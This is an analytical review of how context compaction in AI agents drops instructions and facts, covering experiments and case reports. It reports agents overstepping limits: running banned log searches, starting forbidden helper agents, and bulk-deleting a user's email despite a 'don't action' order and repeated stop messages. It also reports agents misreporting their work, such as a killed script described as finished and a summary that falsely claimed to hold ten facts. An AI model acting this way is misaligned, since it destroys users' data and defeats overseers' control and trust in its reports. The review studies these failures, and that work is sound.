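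The researchers report lost rules by model but not by compaction method, so we also can't tell whether agents with access to the file followed the rules more often. The best evidence that an agent noticed the omission would be that it searched the file for the user's instructions before submitting its work. Opening the file straight after a compaction would be weaker evidence, because the summary had just mentioned the file.

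### Ten facts shown once

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, examined what an agent went back for. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, read ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, from a file that the experimenter then deleted. The agent spent sixteen phases checking 64 source files, a workload meant to force constant compaction. In a closing phase, the agent was prompted to write the ten facts into its report.

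The agent compacted its context 108 times, and 106 of the summaries contained none of the ten facts. The other two came straight after one of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into its context. Two summaries later the facts were gone again. Every summary held either all ten or none, which suggests that the model kept or dropped them as a group.

The final report nevertheless contained all ten facts. The agent had used 38 commands to look for them in the log files where Claude Code stores its sessions, although every phase's prompt banned such commands. Saha describes this as an agent building the memory that its harness had failed to provide, though the agent had simply found an old transcript. The search shows that Haiku could recognise that it lacked the facts and look for them instead of inventing them. But the prompt had already revealed the gap by asking for ten specific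 facts. The agent had no reason to want them during the audit itself, and it searched for them only in the closing phase.

In a second run, the harness inserted the ten facts into the context after every compaction, 138 times in all. The final report was again complete. The facts were in the model's context each time it wrote a summary, but the first three summaries and the last 72 contained none of them.

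That agent also lost track of its task, because nobody had stored the list of which files belonged to which phase. It skipped two phases and made up its own numbering, including a "Phase 52" in an audit that had sixteen phases. It then searched the logs 37 times, queried its memory store nine times and started three forbidden helper agents to find a task specification that had never existed. In this case the agent acted, without a prompt, as if something was missing. It had indeed lost information, but it was mistaken about what it had lost, and later summaries repeated the false numbering.

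Haiku also described its own summaries inaccurately. In a pilot run, it wrote in its first summary that it had kept all ten facts, but the summary contained none of them. A claim like this gives an agent that reads the summary a reason not to look for the missing facts.

Each version of the experiment ran only once, on a small model, so the result is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Saha also wrote the memory software used in the second run.

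Saha's other experiment tested whether agents consult a memory store without prompting. Claude Sonnet 5 had to add a feature to a large open-source program. In one run, its store already held four relevant notes, and its instructions explained how to use the memory tools, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed to notice a gap, since the notes held information it had never seen in that session.

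### Repeated work

An agent that re-reads a file may be recovering text it has lost. Saha counted 61 re-reads in nine runs of that coding task, and 24 of them returned to text the agent had first read before a compaction. Three runs accounted for 55 of the 61, and four had none. However, an agent can re-read a file without knowing that it once had the contents, since a new agent given the same summary would open the same files.

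Repetition can also happen when nothing is missing. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required answering questions from files, databases, documents and the web. In its version of compaction, the agent rewrites a short working memory after every step instead of waiting for the context to fill. The study grouped the models by their behaviour without compaction. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra investigated before answering. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 often answered without looking at the data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash tended to give up early.

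Compaction increased repeated actions in all three groups, including the strongest models, but changed average accuracy by at most two points. GPT-5.5 was the most extreme case. On a benchmark of business questions, 42% of its runs reached 100 or more model calls with compaction, and none did without it. For example, GPT-5.5 normally took five to seven calls to work out which of four stock exchanges had the most valuable mining firms on average. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then used about 300 more actions to check it.

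For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, 81% of the repeated actions re-checked a value that was still in the working memory. On the business questions, most models kept 92 to 100% of their computed values after each rewrite. So most of this repetition was not an attempt to recover a lost result. Sourati and colleagues attribute it to models distrusting their results. A model might have reason to distrust a result if the memory no longer contains the steps that led to it, but the study doesn't test this.

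Salle and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5.3-Codex. In the runs with the most compactions, the model spent most of its time re-running the same tests and re-reading the same files. Compaction may have caused this repetition, but the reverse is also possible, since an agent stuck in a loop fills its context faster and so compacts more often.

### Checking a summary before the agent uses it

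*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that compaction caused in two small open-weight models, and estimates that about 90% came from omissions and the rest from summaries that added or altered something. In one web-research task, the agent had three candidate answers, Tom, Declan and Brian, and had partly verified only Tom. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. The agent then investigated Declan, never returned to Tom, who was the right answer, and got the task wrong. Its steps after the compaction were sensible given the summary, so they would not have alerted the agent or anyone watching it to the omission.

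Their solution is to check the summary against what the agent does before reading it. While one copy of the model writes the summary, the agent continues for a few steps with its full history. By default, the same model then checks whether the summary includes the plans and facts that the agent used in those steps. If the agent's next step was to keep verifying Tom, a summary that omits Tom fails the check, and the system repairs it.

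This raised success rates in every setting, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Running the summary in parallel without the check brought almost no gain, so the improvement came from the comparison. The checker didn't have to be strong. In one setting, a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better as the checker than the agent's own 9-billion-parameter model. Comparing a summary with text that shows what it should contain is much easier than what the agent has to do afterwards with only the summary.

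The check covers only the two to four steps that the agent typically takes while the summary is being written. Among errors that changed what the agent did, 97% affected the next step on web research, and 88% had an effect within three steps on coding tasks. But a summary could omit a rule such as "do not touch the billing folder" and still pass the check, unless the agent relied on that rule during those steps.

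## Asked about lost text: admitting the loss or inventing an answer

In a small test that asked Claude about earlier text after heavy compaction, it admitted the loss every time it lacked the answer. In other tests, models often gave false answers when their notes still contained an old mistake, and even the more cautious models did so when the software required an answer.

### Confabulation in patients and in models

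The word "confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the symptom more than a century ago. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes patients with amnesia who act on false ideas, mostly drawn from their old habits, and justify their actions with invented stories. One, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after an aneurysm burst, believed she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients.

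*Stranger than Fiction* describes a milder case. Henry, who has frontal brain damage, correctly says he has four children but thinks he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how that is possible, he replies that the children are adopted. He believes what he says, so he isn't lying. His explanation resembles the excuses of the models in Ou's experiment, which claimed that the user had changed their mind.

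Patients can lose memories without confabulating (inventing replacements for them). Schnider's group showed patients a series of pictures, asked them to identify repeats within the series, then ran the test again with the same pictures. Amnesic patients who didn't confabulate kept up their scores. Those who did increasingly mistook pictures from the earlier series for repeats in the current one. They had damage to a region at the base of the frontal lobes or to areas connected to it. Schnider thinks this region normally signals that a memory doesn't belong to the present.

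Other patients do seem to make up memories to fill a gap. According to the research review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer called this "confabulation of embarrassment" in 1901, to distinguish it from a spontaneous, dream-like kind.

Researchers have borrowed the word "confabulation" for language models because "hallucination" suggests a false perception, and a model that only reads text perceives nothing. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, find that human and machine confabulation look alike but have different causes. A model continues text using patterns learned in training, and has no personal memories to lose. Calling its answer a confabulation doesn't imply that the model believes the account, feels embarrassed or once knew the right answer.

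*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer to the same question can change with the random seed. By that definition, an agent that always repeats the same mistake from its summary isn't confabulating.

### Twenty questions about lost facts

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude 2,000 made-up facts about drugs, each with a compound, a target and a measured value, such as a binding affinity of 47.3 nanomolar. Claude then compressed the facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. When asked about 20 of them, chosen at random, it got 8 right, gave no wrong values, and said it didn't have the information for the other 12.

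Twenty questions are too few to show that Claude rarely invents answers. If it gives a wrong answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent questions is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong answers is about 14%. Claude could invent a lost fact only in the 12 cases where it had lost one, and for those the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%.

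The number of correct answers is also suspiciously high. The facts average about 55 characters, so a 3,000-character summary could hold only about 54 of them word for word, less than 3% of the total. Abbreviating them would help, but 40% would still be hard to reach. In another test in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions correctly after twofold compression and none after compression of 5 to 20 times. Zahn and Chana ran the 36.7-fold test with only one random seed, so something unusual about that run may explain the difference.

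The questions also made it easy for Claude to admit the loss. Each one named the missing item, so Claude only had to check whether its summary contained that compound and target. Claude also had no obvious default answer to give, because a binding affinity of 47.3 is not a value anyone would assume.

Zahn and Chana also had Claude compact a conversation that specified unusual project settings, such as seven retries after an error instead of the usual three. They report that when the summary omitted a setting, the model went back to the default without expressing any doubt.

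### An old mistake in the notes

A model may be more likely to give a false answer if its notes contain one. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with simple sums. In one example, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46. The pens came to $18, but Kwon told the model they came to $27, so it calculated a total of $55. He then started a new session with only a short note from the first, told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong, and asked it to check.

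With a blank note, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 each declined to answer in all 96 trials. When the note contained only the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Every one of Grok's wrong answers was the old total, even though Kwon had just told it that part of the sum was wrong. He concedes that a model with a blank note is almost certain to decline, since it has nothing to calculate with.

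Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined to answer both when the note was blank and when it wasn't. One was the small GPT-4o mini, so their caution didn't depend on model size. Kwon then had them reply through a form with a required number field, a format many software tools use.

| Model | Free reply: gave a wrong answer | Required number: repeated the old total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
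| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

When the note was blank but a number was required, no model ever gave the old total, though most still entered a wrong number. Those numbers were closer to confabulation in the narrow sense than the old total, which was a consistent error the models had taken from the note.

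When Kwon let the models enter "INSUFFICIENT" in the form instead of an answer, Grok's wrong answers dropped from 57% to 0%, but Llama's rose from 17% to 48%. Both models got nearly every sum right when the note contained the prices and quantities instead of the old total.

A model can also admit a gap and invent an answer in the same reply. In Kwon's test with recorded dialogues, Claude Opus 4.8 warned that a time was unverified but still gave the wrong time on half of its answer lines. A program that read only the answer line would miss the warning.

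### Right answers without the evidence

An invented answer can also be correct. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a philosophy paper, argues that falsity shouldn't be part of the definition of confabulation, because the same process could produce a true statement by luck. Models can also answer correctly from what they learned in training, so it's hard to tell from accuracy alone whether they noticed that text was missing.

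Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, shortened texts and asked the model GPT-6 Luna whether the shortened versions supported various claims. For some true claims, at most a fifth of the meaningful words in the evidence had survived. The model still judged 56.0% of these claims to be supported when a program had deleted individual words, and 26.8% when the researchers had deleted whole sentences at random. The remaining words may have been enough to support some claims, but the texts are older than the model, so it may also have recognised them from training.

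In another version, Yao and colleagues let the model answer "not enough info". They kept the sentences that seemed most useful for one claim, then asked about other claims. Accuracy on those other claims was 25.2 points higher than with random deletion when they scored answers against the original labels, but there was no detectable difference when they scored against what the remaining text supported.

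They also asked the model directly to rate whether a shortened passage contained the information needed for a question. Its ratings tended to be lower when the evidence was gone. But restoring the full text for the quarter of questions with the lowest ratings raised overall accuracy only from 67% to 74%, compared with 89% when the model had the full text for every question. Restoring it for a random quarter produced most of the same gain.

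### Reflections on the wrong task

An agent can give a false account of its task even when no text is missing. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo using Reflexion in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and move objects.

The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 environments. In 16 of these, at least half of its reflections after the first nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 environments named the right object, although ALFWorld restated the task before every attempt. In one case, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

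The agent had the correct task in its context each time and only needed to follow it instead of its own notes, so this isn't a case of lost context. ALFWorld reported only whether the attempt had succeeded, which left the agent without an explanation for its failure. When asked what went wrong, it was therefore likely to guess. Dixit and colleagues found fewer repetitive notes in programming tasks, where the agent could see which test had failed. The tasks differ in other ways too, so feedback may not be the only reason.

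The zero out of 121 also overstates how often the agent was mistaken. Dixit and colleagues counted any reflection that didn't name the right object as confabulated, which would include a sensible note about searching the drawers first. Their figures for the 16 environments conflict. They report that the agent took 7.6 attempts on average to solve them, but list none as solved within ten attempts. If the agent eventually got the mug into the coffee machine, it can't have relied only on its notes about a tomato.

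When the researchers erased the notes before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 environments on the first try, so the notes had hindered it there. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts. The newer GPT-4o mini named the right object in every reflection but also solved only two environments. Another remedy, listing the agent's failed actions in the prompt, raised the share of reflections that named the right object to 86%, but much of the rise probably came from repeating the task description in the same prompt.

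### When a memory tool removes the doubt

Sometimes the missing text is only a word or two expressing doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, which extract "facts" from conversations and store them for later sessions. After a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion, mem0 stored as fact that Alice had administrator access. Both tools turned the remark into a definite statement in every trial, while a simpler tool that stored the conversation word for word never did.

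Alice was really only a "viewer", with limited access, but an agent that controlled access relied on the stored note and approved every request that an administrator could make. Wrong approvals also happened without a false remark. In some of Kwon's test sessions, Alice had lost her administrator role and the tools never received the change. The agent then wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

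Kwon also tested whether warnings help, by presenting the same note in three ways. In a version about a project budget, the wordings were:

- **Stated as fact:** the remaining budget and nothing else.
- **Labelled unverified:** the same figure, with a remark that nobody had kept the ledger entries behind it or reconciled it.
- **Marked as not to be trusted:** the same figure, with a warning that it was unreliable and an instruction to escalate any decision that depended on it, instead of approving or denying the request.

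The table gives the results for the access agent, first with a false note and then with a correct one.

| Note and outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, stated as fact: wrongly approved | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| False, labelled unverified: wrongly approved | 18% | 33% | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| False, not to be trusted: wrongly approved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
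| Correct, stated as fact: needlessly escalated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct, labelled unverified: needlessly escalated | 42% | 74% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Correct, not to be trusted: needlessly escalated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The "unverified" label made the Claude models more careful, but it also made them escalate many decisions they could have made from a correct note. Qwen ignored the label in both cases. The strongest wording stopped the wrong approvals only because the models escalated everything. That wording combined a warning with an instruction, so we can't tell how much effect the warning had by itself.

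These results suggest that a warning label can change how cautious a model is without helping it tell good notes from bad ones. A harness that adds "this summary may be incomplete" would probably have the same problem, though Kwon didn't test summary headers.

Letting the agent also check a staff directory worked much better. With it, the three models that Kwon tested made no wrong approvals and escalated nothing. The directory was always correct, but a real one might contain errors.

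Kwon also found that a model can recognise that a note is uncertain and still act on it. Given a note that Alice was "reportedly" an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 19 requests and acknowledged the uncertainty in 18 of its explanations. GPT-4o mini and Llama approved requests without mentioning it. Neither Claude model approved anything improper when the note said "probably", so the wording affected decisions even though the underlying claim was the same.

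Kwon reduced wrong approvals from 45% to 10% by telling the memory tool to keep expressions of doubt. The agent still acted normally on statements that users had made confidently.

### What this means for the billing folder

Suppose the harness has dropped the oldest messages, and the manager asks, "What did I tell you about the billing folder?" She is asking directly about the missing text, nothing in the context suggests an answer, and the agent can reply in its own words. Under similar conditions, Claude admitted that it had lost text, so a good model would probably do the same here.

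A summary that reads "Billing folder sorted by date, as requested" gives the agent a ready but false answer. Kwon's tests suggest that some models would repeat it even if the manager said something was wrong. A more cautious model might also enter "none" if it had to complete a form with a required field for folders to leave alone.

If the manager writes only "Now delete the duplicates", the agent can follow the usual practice and delete them all without having to say what it remembers, much as Claude returned to the usual number of retries. Agents can also volunteer false accounts of their own work. In one case report, an agent told its user that a killed script had finished.

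## Case reports from systems in use

In the experiments so far, researchers removed the text themselves and knew what a good answer would look like. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn of an omission only when they find the damage and trace it to its cause. Most of the resulting reports are one person's uncorroborated account, but they do describe what happened next, including whether the user or a later session believed what the model wrote.

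### The inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, to manage her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

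The same routine had worked for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent then lost the instruction and began deleting mail in bulk. Willison (2026), a weblog entry that reproduces her posts, describes a screenshot of what followed. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, told the agent not to do that at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. It kept running commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She ran to the computer and killed the processes.

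Yue's explanation is plausible. Wang and colleagues modelled their email experiment on this case, using 460 emails that overflowed a 100,000-token limit, and their agent deleted mail only after compaction. But the summary that OpenClaw wrote for Yue hasn't been published, so we can't check whether it omitted her instruction. Yue had doubts herself, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed something. The other email accounts may also have contributed. If the summary merged the two requests into one job of archiving old mail, a request for suggestions would have become permission to act.

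A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since she sent them while it was deleting. The messages may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have received them and carried on. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", but none of the messages in the screenshot was just that word.

### "Yes, I remember"

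Afterwards Yue reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act until she approved, and asked, "do you remember that?" Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the reply, which begins, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her the plan or getting her OK. It apologised and said it had saved the rule in a file called MEMORY.md. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* presents the reply as the agent acknowledging that it remembered the order.

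The agent's apology doesn't show that it still had the original instruction in its context. Yue's question restated the rule, said that the agent had broken it, and mentioned that she had killed the processes. A model that had lost the instruction could have written the same apology from her question and the record of its recent commands.

The apology doesn't show that the agent had forgotten, either. If the summary had kept the rule, "I remember" was true and the agent had disobeyed an instruction it still had. Wang and colleagues saw this happen. When they repeated the constraint after compaction, their agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails.

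Yue would have learned more by asking an open question before restating the rule, such as "What did I tell you about acting on my email?" She could also have asked about a rule she never gave, such as leaving her bank's messages alone. If the agent had claimed to remember that one too, its "yes" to the real rule would have been very weak evidence that it remembered the rule.

The claim about MEMORY.md is easier to test because she could open the file. Checking would be worthwhile, since Saha's agent reported keeping ten facts in a summary that contained none of them. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file survives compaction, so the rule would have been safer there from the start.

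The press coverage adds no independent evidence because all of it is based on Yue's posts, and some of it differs from them. In its message, the agent mentioned hundreds of emails, but Gizmodo reports that it deleted her entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails.

### The script that never finished

Yue could see the damage as it happened, but the error described in Tamba's *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) passed through two more sessions before anyone found it. On 11 July 2026 Tamba was using Claude Code to run a script that sent a series of requests, labelled A1 to Z3, to an outside service and was meant to save the answers in a single file.

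| Stage | What it had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The script, in a session with Claude Opus 4.7 | Answers from the outside service | Printed results for A1 and A2, then hit a time limit that killed it before it saved them |
| Compaction summary | The session so far, including the printed results | Recorded A1 and A2 as completed, with specific values |
| New session with Claude Opus 4.6 | The summary | Treated both as confirmed |
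| Separate Claude chat | What Tamba passed on from the summary | Also treated both as confirmed |
| Tamba's check of the output file | The file itself | No successful entries, and 11 failed requests |

By Tamba's account, the values for A1 and A2 were real and had appeared on the screen, although Tamba writes in the subtitle that such tools "fabricate" confirmed results. The summary left out that the time limit had killed the script and that nothing had been written to the file. Without those facts, a partial result looks finished, much as Kwon's memory tools turned a casual remark about Alice into a definite statement.

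The summary also had no visible gap, because it listed A1 and A2 as done and gave their values. The model in the next session could still have found the problem by opening the output file, even if it didn't suspect the summary. The chat is weaker evidence about models, because the model there had only Tamba's word to go on, and Tamba believed the summary too.

If the time limit killed the script before it saved anything, something else must have written the 11 failures to the file. All 11 were "HTTP 400" errors, meaning the server rejected the requests as invalid, whereas A1 and A2 had gone through. The file may have come from a different run, in which case it doesn't show what happened in this one. Tamba doesn't explain the discrepancy.

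The cause is also unclear. When the system kills a script like this, it reports exit code 143. Claude Code may never have shown this code to the model, or the model may have left it out of the summary. Tamba blames the compaction mechanism but concedes that Anthropic hasn't documented it in enough detail to show whether the omission was a design decision or an oversight.

Tamba lists three more failures from the same two days:

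- The model reported that a database was synchronising properly, although it had silently failed to do so for twenty days.
- It treated a lookup function as applied when nobody had run it.
- It described a file listing as current when the listing was weeks old.

In these cases the model trusted what was in its context, but Tamba doesn't say that compaction removed anything. The evidence about summaries therefore comes from one event, which one person observed on one computer. Tamba gives steps for reproducing the event but doesn't report having repeated it. In a single informal test, OpenAI's Codex correctly distinguished completed runs from interrupted ones, but this was in a new session without a long history. Tamba has since deleted the records of that test and doesn't claim it as reproducible evidence.

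Tamba proposes that a harness should keep each command's exit code with its output. If the code shows that the command failed, the harness should either check the saved files or label the result as unconfirmed. Checking the files seems better, because Kwon found that some models ignored such labels and others became too cautious even when the label was right.

### Fifteen per cent of a lecture

Furst and Venkateshwaran (2026), in *Stan*, could directly test what caused their system's failure. They built an assistant for a thermodynamics course at the University of Delaware. Part of it reads lecture transcripts and produces summaries, lists of questions, moments of confusion, and anecdotes for the instructor. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which they ran on their own hardware with the program Ollama.

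Ollama's default context window was 2,048 tokens, and a transcript was about 13,000. Where the researchers hadn't set a larger window, the model received only about the first 15% of each transcript, or eight to nine minutes of an average lecture. Some results were empty, and others were loose prose instead of the fixed structure requested. Still others looked well formed but contained invented exam problems, or question-and-answer sets with made-up web addresses.

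The model gave no sign that its input had been truncated. The only external clue was that an analysis took about 2 seconds instead of about 60. Furst and Venkateshwaran raised the window to 16,384 tokens, and the truncation failures went away. The cause is clearer here than in the other two cases because changing one setting fixed the problem, though they don't report how many of their analyses were truncated.

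The clue may have been harder to notice than those two numbers suggest. The paper also reports that the model summarised a full lecture in 5.6 seconds, and that the workstation ran four kinds of analysis on 35 lectures in about 15 minutes, or roughly 6 seconds per analysis. The figure of 60 seconds may come from a slower machine or a different kind of run, and few people would notice a drop from 6 seconds to 2.

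Truncation also wasn't the only thing that made this model invent material. When the researchers first asked it to find, classify and filter the questions in each lecture in one step, it returned exactly eight questions, with fabricated timestamps, for 26 of the 35 lectures. Splitting the job into two steps fixed this, so a cut transcript was apparently not the cause. The model seems to have filled in the requested form whenever the job was too hard, as larger models did when Kwon required a number. A careful reader with only the opening minutes of a lecture could still have summarised those minutes accurately.

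Ollama could have caught this without the model's help. It had both the transcript and the limit, so it could have compared them and refused the request or warned the user.

### Reasoning cleared on every turn

A developer's report can be more reliable than a user's, because the developer can read the code that removed the text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that removed the model's reasoning. To save money, Anthropic changed Claude Code on 26 March 2026 to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the harness cleared all but the most recent block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current work disappeared.

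Claude could still see its edits and tool calls but not its earlier reasoning, and it carried on "increasingly without memory of why" it had made them. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The report doesn't mention any session in which Claude remarked that its reasoning was missing, but it also doesn't say whether anyone looked for one. Users' allowances also ran out faster, which Anthropic believes happened because the constant changes to the history prevented the API from reusing earlier processing.

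The bug affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until 10 April. It got past code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. For part of that time, Claude Code was also running at a lower default reasoning effort, so some of the complaints may have been unrelated to the missing text.

Between those two dates, sessions that users resumed after an hour lost their reasoning, while similar sessions before and after kept it. Anthropic could search both groups for remarks about missing reasoning and compare the rates. Outside researchers could presumably run a version of the test too, since the harness cleared the reasoning through a setting in the Anthropic API. Napa and colleagues couldn't edit the hidden reasoning of closed models, but this setting removes whole blocks of it.

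### What stays behind after compaction

Claude's unexplained edits in those sessions came from remnants of a history that the model no longer had in full. In *The most hated part of Claude Code is compaction. But why?*, Ethayarajh calls such remnants "context ghosts". They influence what the agent does but don't contain enough information for it to behave as the user expects. According to the essay, the agent typically makes unchecked assumptions about what it did earlier, departs slightly from earlier plans, and wastes tokens on things it has already tried.

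Ethayarajh distinguishes this from plain forgetting, or "context amnesia". An agent that had lost everything would have to ask what the task was, but an agent with remnants has enough information to continue. Tamba's second session fits the first effect on the list. Yue's agent may be another example if its keep list came from work it did before the compaction, but the screenshot doesn't show when it made that keep list.

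The essay also sets out what perfect compaction would achieve:

π(y | x, summary) ≈ π(y | x, history), for every x

Here π is the probability that the model gives response y to the next message x. With a perfect summary, the model would respond to anything the user might write next as it would with the full history. Ethayarajh points out that a summary generally can't achieve this, and argues that it wouldn't be enough anyway, because people don't judge probabilities evenly. Losing a minor constraint might barely change the model's likely responses and still strike the user as a massive failure.

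That may explain some complaints, but not the inbox experiment, where the agent's actions did change after compaction. The essay offers no measurements, only anecdotes, such as a Reddit user whose agent skipped planning and went straight to coding after compaction. It suggests that agents should be open about what a summary kept and dropped, perhaps by listing the differences or asking more questions.

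*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026), a user's report published in October, describes what happened after a compaction in late September. EshAlora had been writing a thriller with Claude models since August, in a single chat of more than six thousand messages. After the compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 continued the story without several recent events and filled in one of them with a wrong guess. When EshAlora asked whether it could see anything from the past, it said that it couldn't see the earlier text and had only a brief summary and its own notes.

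This was a better question than Yue's because it didn't contain the answer. The reply is consistent with the controlled tests in which models admitted a loss when asked, but here the model guessed before admitting it. The guess is also hard to interpret, because writing fiction involves inventing events, and the model may have treated the gap as something to fill with invented ones.

The model then tried to recover the text and failed twice. After earlier compactions, the app had told it that a file held the full conversation, but this time the file began at the compaction. A tool for reading old chats returned a message that a safety filter had flagged the chat. EshAlora confirmed the state of the file from exported data, but knows the tool's message only from what the models reported.

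### How an error travels, and how often

Tamba traced one false entry from a summary to a later session. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) systematically traces 35 failed test runs back to the actions that caused the failures. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in a summary. Nothing in the recorded outputs supported 22 of those entries, and three contradicted an output. The runs covered only ten scenarios, but the pattern holds when repeated failures of the same kind in one scenario are counted once (15 of 19 cases).

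These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how likely a false entry is to cause a failure. Successful runs may also have contained unsupported entries.

An entry can also mislead an agent by widening its task. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave another untouched. The summary included an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere". The agent did so, and the failing tests exposed the mistake. Yue had no such check on her inbox, and Tamba had none until someone opened the file.

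Some developers try to stop errors when the agent reads the summary. Hermes, an open-source agent, puts a notice on every summary telling the model to treat it as background, not as active instructions. That might help when a summary turns suggestions into orders, but it would do less for Tamba's problem, where the summary made a false statement about the past and gave no order.

We can't learn from case reports how common any of this is. A case is reported only if someone notices the damage, traces it to missing text and thinks it worth writing up. That excludes omissions nobody discovers, which makes failures look rarer than they are. It also excludes sessions where an agent sees that something is missing, asks the user and carries on correctly, which makes failures look more common. We don't know which bias is larger. Estimating rates requires whole collections of sessions, such as the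 one in which Salle and colleagues counted lost constraints.

The reports give even less evidence of whether a model noticed a gap. Opus 4.6 may have found nothing odd in Tamba's summary, or it may have had some doubt that didn't affect its answer, and its behaviour would look the same either way. In Kwon's case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted in its explanations that Alice's role was uncertain but approved her requests anyway. A model's failure to mention a gap or act on it is therefore poor evidence that it didn't notice.

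Better records would settle some of the simpler questions. Yue's case would be much clearer if OpenClaw had saved the summary next to the conversation, because anyone could then check whether it included the rule. A harness has the summary during compaction and can store it using almost no extra resources.
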